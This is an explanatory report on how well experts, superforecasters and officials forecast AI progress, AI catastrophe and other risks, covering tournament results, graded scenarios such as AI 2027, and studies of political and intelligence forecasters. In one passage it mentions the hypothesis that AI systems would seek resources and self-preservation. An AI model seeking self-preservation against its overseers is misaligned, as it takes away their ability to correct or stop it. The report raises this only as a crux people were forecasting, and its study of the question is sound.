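The median person in either group would have learned nothing about the risk from the answers to some of the questions that commentators discuss most: whether AI speeds up American economic growth, whether it writes successful apps and review articles, whether it becomes a partisan issue, and whether the government requires testing before release. Economic results therefore probably won't settle the argument about extinction.

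The sceptics did name events that would alarm them, but even these left their forecasts low. If AI systems caused two separate incidents with large and increasing numbers of deaths, the median sceptic would go to only 1.3%. Consistency limits how much a sceptic can expect to move. Somebody at 0.1% who gave a probability $x$ to later holding a forecast of 1% or more would need

$$x \times 1\% \le 0.1\%$$

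which means that $x$ can't exceed 10%. A small expected change is therefore partly a consequence of having started with a confident forecast, and says little about open-mindedness.

These conditional forecasts are sensitive to how the question is asked. In the ten-minute version of the question about deadly incidents, the median forecast among concerned participants would have risen to 37% after such an incident. In the slower, more carefully worded version, it would have fallen to 17% after the same kind of event. Perhaps an hour's thought led people to consider how governments would respond to such a warning. An official who had seen only one version could have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who had seen only the other.

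With only 11 people on each side, most of the rankings could also be due to chance, though this is less likely for the concerned group's top questions. Some questions on important topics scored poorly because of their wording. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation. But a question about published demonstrations of it had no information value for the median person in either group, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. The researchers also tested each crux separately. Several surprises together might close much more of the gap than any one of them, but the study doesn't estimate how much.

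### Agreement over the next thousand years

The two groups agreed far more about whether AI will become powerful than about when it will become dangerous. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

| Question | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
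| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The severe effects in the third row include extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The gap of more than 150 times between the two sides' forecasts almost disappeared on this question. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called the sceptics' forecast on it one of the most thought-provoking results of the work.

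The question changed both the outcome and the period, so the comparison needs some care. In the second row, where only the outcome changes, the concerned group's figure is still 32 times the sceptics'. The longer period therefore probably explains much of the agreement, although low well-being is also an easier condition to meet than mass death. Forecasts for the year 3000 deserve even less trust than forecasts for 2100, as several participants said. One sceptic agreed with Tetlock's older view that long-term forecasts of this kind are very unreliable.

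Still, the answers help explain the dispute. Many of the sceptics do not believe that AI is safe, but they think that a dangerous system will take longer to arrive, that killing everyone would be hard, and that people will have time to respond. One of them expected to be more worried about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The concerned group expects most of the danger before 2100, from systems that could dominate the world within a few decades.

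The word "sceptic" can be misleading for policy. One member of that group wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

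## How past predictions about AI turned out

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, but the tournament's participants also answered questions with much closer deadlines, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Other groups have since checked what AI researchers, company heads and campaigners predicted about the 2020s. Most of these checks concern what AI systems can do, few concern the harm they cause, and none concerns a catastrophe. The record therefore helps in judging catastrophe forecasts only if skill at predicting capabilities carries over to predicting harm, and then to catastrophe.

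### The tournament's first 38 results

The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions, presumably because many of the tournament's 59 topics had several dates. AI progress surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
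|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, though they too gave the actual outcomes only about one chance in four. How strongly this counts against the superforecasters depends on whether it is four mistakes or one. If the four outcomes were independent, the evidence in favour of the experts' view of AI would be

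$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

to 1. But rapid improvement in large language models probably drove all four, and anyone who failed to foresee it would have missed them together. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the ratio is somewhere between 2 and 4.

Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. A general habit of expecting slow change would explain why the superforecasters did better than the experts on both of these questions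 and worse on AI.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that never predicts a disaster is accurate as long as none occurs.

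The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the group to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median helps when forecasters' errors offset each other, but most of the errors on AI were in the same direction.

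### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate participants in this tournament were no less worried than the rest, and not noticeably more worried either. The result therefore doesn't support people who favour the superforecasters' low extinction estimates because superforecasters are accurate, or people who favour the worried experts because they saw AI progress coming.

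It does not follow that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. A score from 38 questions, many of them affected by the same events, measures skill poorly, and poor measurement hides real relationships. If beliefs about risk are measured perfectly and accuracy isn't, the standard correction is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill instead of luck. Suppose that share is a quarter. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15, and among 169 people chance alone can easily produce a figure that large. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3 and would probably have shown up. So the result is decent evidence against a strong link and weak evidence against a modest one.

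Nearly all the participants were also good forecasters, which makes it hard to detect the effect of forecasting skill. Most of the questions had nothing to do with AI.

The missed forecasts of AI progress are a reason to raise the sceptics' estimates, but perhaps a weaker one than they seem. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If catastrophe requires such systems, raising that 90% to 100% would only increase a 0.12% forecast of catastrophe to about 0.13%. The speed of progress matters more to the sceptics' argument that people will have time to respond. The Olympiad gold medal came ten years before the typical superforecaster expected it, so sceptics who were counting on slow progress have reason to reconsider.

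More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

Experts were still underestimating AI at the end of 2025. In November and December, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its long-running expert panel, to predict the best score any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a collection of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes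 that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The forecast was wrong, but the miss is less dramatic than "five years early" suggests. A reader noted under the article that the test had 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The problems also change over time, so later models could score lower on a new set.

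A separate survey gives a different picture of forecasters' ability. Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 replied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results:

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
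| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

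These forecasters did well on two benchmarks, guessed too high on one and too low on two. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true result, and about 81% of the ranges for the benchmarks did. That is nearly perfect calibration, but hundreds of people were forecasting the same five numbers, so the figure might have been much worse in a different year.

Respondents were much worse at predicting the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, and only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even the correct one, combined with growth at the top of the range many respondents expected, would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion. Public concern about technology, by contrast, barely rose.

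The sample was unusually worried about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The respondents predicted most benchmarks quite well, which is some evidence against dismissing everyone with such views as detached from reality. Those who expected the machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them by then, but the difference could well be luck ($p = 0.39$).

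Two well-known people in the field did well overall. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, finished third, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. The article's author was wrong about FrontierMath. In May he said publicly that he expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he attributes part of the error to overreacting to one impressive new model.

### Grading "AI 2027"

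Unlike Cotra and Wildeford, who answered questions set by someone else, the AI Futures Project chose what to predict when it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence follows within a year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. It finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted speed and that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace.

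The forecasters graded their own predictions, and their figure depends on several choices. They averaged within categories, such as revenue or computing power, before averaging across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They prefer the category method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. That seems reasonable, and since it makes their scenario look less accurate, it gives little sign that they graded themselves generously.

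The project tracks progress in coding using METR's measure of the longest software tasks a system completes 80% of the time. The length of these tasks grew at 1.04 times the speed implied by a central run of the project's own model, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown on the project's published graph, which contained an error. Progress was therefore either almost exactly on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on whether the model run or the graph counts as the prediction.

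Other predictions had mixed results. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would earn $18 billion a year by late 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. The scenario put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors now estimate zero to two months.

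The estimated speed-up that AI gives to AI research was far below what the scenario predicted. An author told Second Thoughts, a website that had assessed the scenario, in a comment that this was mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Part of the error was therefore in estimating the speed-up at the time, before any forecasting.

The descriptive predictions leave the authors more room for judgement. They marked the statement that AI agents would be "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice as broadly accurate, but a sympathetic reader would probably have done so however 2025 had turned out. They acknowledge that a long passage about how companies train AI systems was already true when they wrote it and was "an easy one".

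Treating the scenario as a forecast is also a problem because one of its authors thought events would probably move more slowly. In a comment under *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list of dated predictions, he put the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about an 80% chance that reality would be slower. It was slower, so the score of 65% does not count against him, though it may count against readers who took 2027 as the expected date. The project later dropped some of the older predictions, regraded the rest and put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. The claims that made the scenario famous, about AI research without humans and the arrival of superintelligence, remain untested.

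Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2027 project, owes some of his reputation to a 2021 essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years that followed. The essay does seem to have been a considerable achievement. But people hear about it because it held up, and they don't hear about the 2021 scenarios that failed, so its success is weaker evidence of Kokotajlo's forecasting skill than it would be if someone had picked him out before the results were known.

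*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by an outsider, grades the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted human-level AI by 2027. The grader counts three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by an investor, has a longer record. It has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the predictions came without probabilities, nobody can say whether 48% is good. The forecasters would be well calibrated if they had been 50% sure of each prediction, but very overconfident if they had been 90% sure.

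### What happened to the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known failed prediction was about radiologists' jobs. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The New Republic also quotes his less famous next remark, that it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over that period. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and there is a shortage of them. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5% by 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

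Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates what Hinton predicted from what he recommended. The distinction matters because AI could have become better at reading scans without making radiologists unnecessary. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Public health insurers in the US pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Cheaper and faster imaging, partly thanks to AI, has even helped increase the number of scans that need a radiologist.

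Hinton later told the New York Times that his prediction about radiologists had been too broad, and that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

His advice also did harm. The doctor in training who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so a student put off in 2016 might otherwise have qualified in time for the shortage.

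It would be unfair to judge Hinton's calibration on a single forecast, since someone who is 90% sure of each of ten things should expect to be wrong about one. His catastrophe estimate is also much more tentative. He calls it a guess, which he never said of his forecast about radiologists. But that mistake is still relevant, because he understood the technology very well and misjudged what would happen when it reached hospitals, insurers and patients. Forecasting a catastrophe also requires predicting how a system's capabilities will affect the world, and knowledge of neural networks helps less with that part.

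### From a virology test to a laboratory bench

Two studies of AI and biological weapons quantified the same step from capability to harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

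Most participants did not expect AI to pass the test until after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, one of the test's developers, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had passed it by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3's score as 43.8%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

People in the AI Digest survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and the company did. This is a prediction about risk only in a limited sense, because a company sets its own rating based on what it judges its product might enable, and can raise it without anybody having been harmed.

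A trial in an actual laboratory went the other way. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half or so could use the internet, and the others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete the three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the medians:

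| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups of novices were about the same size, these results mean that five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and newer models may help more. But the forecast of 27% looks much too high, since it would have meant about 20 people succeeding with AI.

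Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would answer hard questions about virology and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. This resembles Hinton's mistake, but the pattern isn't universal, since AI revenue grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected. The virologists' result is a bigger problem for anyone choosing advisers, because they knew the laboratory work best but made the worst predictions of what novices would manage. There were only 17 of them, however, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

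### Warnings and reassurances that nobody can score

These cases are unusual because someone made a numerical forecast and someone else measured the result. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". Their co-authors include both Tetlock and Narayanan, who disagree about much else.

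Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. The outcome and deadline in the 2025 warning are fairly clear, but "could" is compatible with any probability above zero, so people will say he was right if the jobs disappear, but he won't have been proved wrong if they remain. Many warnings of physical harm are hard to prove wrong for the same reason, including the one about AI and mass deaths that Matt Clifford, then advising the British prime minister, gave in 2023.

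Reassuring forecasts can be just as evasive. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Herpfer as saying that most jobs are "probably going to be reasonably safe" in the medium run, as long as AI doesn't leap to something like general intelligence. People worried about AI expect that leap, so his forecast leaves out the case in dispute.

People who revisit a vague prediction of harm can describe the error but not measure it. Second Thoughts notes that an *AI 2027* co-author has acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". The admission is to his credit, but without an earlier figure for how effective he feared it would be, no one can calculate how far off he was.

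### From harm to catastrophe

The laboratory study also provided a small test of whether forecasters who were more accurate about a measurable result held different views about a much larger danger. Its 77 forecasters had estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 who had predicted the trial best. That difference is small compared with the spread of opinion, as the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. As in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had little relation to how worried they were.

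Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their outbreak forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved noticeably closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the results, so some may just have moved towards the group.

Experts in the earlier study put the risk at 0.3%, rising to about 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time of the laboratory survey, yet the new forecasters started from the same 0.3%. Different people took part, so individual experts may not have contradicted themselves. But an official who had used the earlier study to predict how worried experts would be after the advance would have expected a risk estimate five times as high as the one in the later survey.

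The outbreak forecasts will resolve at the end of 2028, and we will probably learn very little from them. If there is no such outbreak, that outcome will have been only about 1.01 times as likely under a forecast of 0.005% as under a forecast of 1%.

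## The measured accuracy of experts and officials in other fields

Governments have long taken expert advice on wars, elections and budgets, and researchers have scored tens of thousands of those experts' judgements. Some groups were very accurate, while others would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The differences between them give some idea of when to trust a forecaster, and of how many of the conditions that favour accuracy exist for AI catastrophe.

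### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years on the best-known study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and by 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them, and Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination.

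Experts answering questions about their own fields barely outperformed people from other fields. They also had trouble predicting changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators better than simple rules that extrapolated base rates. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects the conclusion many reviewers drew, that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

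The joke does fit the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explained events with one big idea. He called those who used many ideas and doubted all of them foxes. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that hedgehogs were fonder of "moreover" and foxes of "however". *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives hedgehogs a score of −0.025 and chance −0.01, where higher is better. A simple rule using contemporary base rates scored 0.00, but two simple rules using the recent past did no better than the hedgehogs.

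Hedgehogs, the experts who relied on one big theory, did worst on long-run questions in their own fields, perhaps because their knowledge gave them more material to fit to the theory. Better-known experts were slightly less accurate than obscure ones, possibly because journalists prefer confident guests with simple stories. Whether experts leaned left or right made no significant difference, though moderates did somewhat better than extremists.

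People who deduce near-certain doom from one theory about superintelligence are reasoning like hedgehogs, as are people who deduce safety from the single observation that earlier technologies did not wipe out humanity. The correlation between fame and poor forecasting is too weak to be much evidence against any particular famous expert.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Most questions in the book resolved within five years. In 1988 and 1997, however, Tetlock had also asked two small groups, of 13 and 34 people, to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Such things change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance. By 2022 the last answers were in:

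| 25-year forecasts | Average probability for changes that happened | Average for changes that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation: specialists | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Nuclear proliferation: others | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Borders: specialists | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |

A forecaster who knew the true base rate and stated it every time would have scored 0.10 on proliferation and 0.17 on borders. Both groups beat those scores, but specialist knowledge helped only with proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable account of why borders move. Forecasting an AI catastrophe would involve both kinds of question, about what a machine can do and about how governments and companies react.

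Specialists on proliferation exaggerated the danger less than the other forecasters did, although the researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger that makes their own field important. Across all periods, 23% of the specialists' forecasts above 50% were false alarms, compared with 45% of the others'. This is evidence against assuming that people who study a danger must overrate it, but it comes from only 15 people, who classified themselves as specialists.

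The study's probability scale was coarse, which matters a good deal for AI. It rose in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told participants to round anything below 5% to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. On that scale, the median superforecaster and the median AI specialist in the 2022 tournament would both have put the chance of AI extinction at zero.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists said 5% within ten years and 40% within a hundred. The others said 13% and 42%. If the risk is the same in every decade, the specialists' ten-year figure implies a hundred-year figure of

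$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

which is what they said. The others' 13% implies about 75%, far above their 42%. These are group averages, so the check is rough, but it suggests that the two groups agreed about the century only because one of them failed to add up its own risks. In the proliferation and border forecasts, too, people tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew longer.

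Longer-range forecasts also more strongly reflected the general beliefs participants already held about the subject. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave war a higher probability, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for ten-year forecasts to 0.77 for hundred-year ones.

The specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, and they have the better scores because none occurred. One nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have given them the worse scores, with an average Brier penalty of 0.85 across the 10- and 25-year forecasts, compared with 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues therefore warn that a sudden disaster will discredit the best forecasters whenever they were more dismissive of it than everyone else. They recommend the logarithmic score for such events.

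### Canadian intelligence analysts

People who forecast for a government as their daily work have the strongest record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave forecasts numerical probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10. One wrote that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months.

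Events fell on the side of 50% that the analysts favoured in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score splits into the same three parts as the imaginary forecasters' scores at the start of this report:

$$\underbrace{0.016}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{0.182}_{\text{gain from sorting}} + \underbrace{0.240}_{\text{difficulty}} = 0.074$$

Sorting removed about 76% of the difficulty. The comparable figure for Tetlock's best political forecasters was around 20%.

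The analysts' remaining error was mostly underconfidence. Events they called 75% likely happened closer to 90% of the time. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policy, which looks like professional caution. People are usually more overconfident on harder questions, so this pattern is also evidence against the idea that the analysts did well because their questions were easy.

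Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about 16% of the forecasts because they used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into numbers, and about a fifth of the rest because their outcomes were ambiguous. Treating the vague forecasts as 50% probabilities raised the Brier score to only 0.097. The same researchers later examined 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers, and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

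### Officials who were too sure

Friedman (2025) found nearly the opposite in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. He collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, studying at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

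The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by rating every statement 50% likely. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, so they knew something about the subject, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. A group of 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys and was about as overconfident.

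The officials also overestimated the chance of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked half of one group for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110%. A survey that asks only for the chance that AI *will* cause a catastrophe may get inflated answers for the same reason.

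| | Canadian analysts | Officials in Friedman's surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Events in the regions they covered | World affairs in general, mostly present facts |
| Who chose the questions | The analysts, in the course of their work | The researcher |
| Procedure | Consultation and a manager's review | 30 to 40 quick answers, alone |
| Average Brier score | 0.074 | 0.280 |
| Typical error | Too cautious | Much too sure |

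The differences between the two groups in the table may explain the gap. The Canadian analysts were specialists, usually with postgraduate degrees, and they had to defend each forecast to a manager and often to other experts. The surveyed officials had little time and did not have to defend their answers to anyone. Mandel and Barnes attribute much of their analysts' accuracy to accountability to sceptical readers. They describe the analysts as working without systematic feedback on the quality of their forecasts, so scored feedback does not explain the accuracy.

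It's impossible to tell how much each difference contributed, because the two groups differed in nearly everything. Review doesn't guarantee accuracy. Friedman cites a study of 99 forecasts by American intelligence analysts, which found them poorly calibrated overall, and another of 199 official American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were very overconfident at first but later improved. The study of 99 forecasts is disputed. It compared intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, and readers had to guess what probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a published commentary, questions the comparison because those guesses closely followed the readers' own opinions.

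Most published estimates of AI catastrophe resemble Friedman's surveys more than the Canadian reports. Researchers filling in questionnaires and company heads answering interviewers respond quickly to questions that someone else chose, and nobody reviews their answers.

Overconfidence of this kind seems fairly easy to reduce. Friedman had 689 randomly chosen participants spend about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, an improvement on the 0.291 of the 643 who did not read it. They would still have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

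### Budget forecasts and the people who need them

The intelligence analysts had no obvious reason to want one answer. Finance ministries often do, because a rosy forecast spares them from cutting spending or raising taxes. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries:

| Average over-optimism | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
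|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, % of GDP | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Economic growth, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Forecast errors normally grow with the forecast period, but unbiased errors should roughly cancel out. These errors became more optimistic on average as the period grew, which Frankel attributes to uncertainty leaving more room for wishful thinking. He estimates that each percentage point of growth above the forecast improves the budget balance by about half a point of GDP. On that basis, optimism about growth would account for roughly 0.9 of the 1.5 points at three years.

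Euro countries, which had promised to keep deficits below 3% of GDP, made even more biased forecasts than other countries. Frankel reports in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* that most of those that broke the limit forecast every year until the 2010 crisis that they would soon be back under it. The rule, meant to discipline budgets, gave governments another reason to adjust their forecasts.

Forecasters' bias can change direction when their incentives change. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After strengthening its commitment to a balanced budget, it overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to lower the risk of missing the target. An agency that will be blamed for a disaster may likewise overestimate the risk of one.

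Some evidence suggests that independence makes official forecasts more accurate. Frankel cites research in which the White House budget office forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve, which are both more independent of the president. His main example is Chile, where he writes that independent expert panels have, since 2000, estimated the long-run trends that determine whether a deficit counts as structural or as a temporary effect of the business cycle. Chile's official forecasts have not been overly optimistic since then, even in booms.

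Chile is only one country, and its growth forecasts were not especially accurate. At one year ahead, they were too low by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the typical country's were too high by half that amount. Chile's panels seem to have removed the wishful thinking, but forecasts can be free of wishful thinking and still be inaccurate. The governments being compared also differ in many other ways, so the comparisons are weaker evidence about motive than randomised studies of partisanship.

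### The conditions for good calibration

Mandel and Barnes mention two other groups with very good calibration, weather forecasters and bridge players. Both face similar questions repeatedly and soon learn the answers. Doctors, by contrast, may be overconfident, perhaps partly because a patient who recovers is unlikely to question the doctor's forecast.

Quick feedback is not enough to make forecasts accurate, though. A finance ministry and everyone else learn within a year or two how wrong its forecast was, yet the bias persisted because the forecast was useful. Forecasters can also do well without formal scoring, as the Canadian analysts did, but most of those analysts' questions resolved within a year, so they could see from the news whether they had been right.

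Experiments give firmer evidence that training improves forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, randomly assigned some participants to a one-hour online course in avoiding common errors, and they forecast significantly better than those who did not take it. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports on two years of such a tournament, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Participants who forecast well tended to keep doing so. The more accurate forecasters tended to be open-minded, know more about politics, have training in probability, and belong to teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

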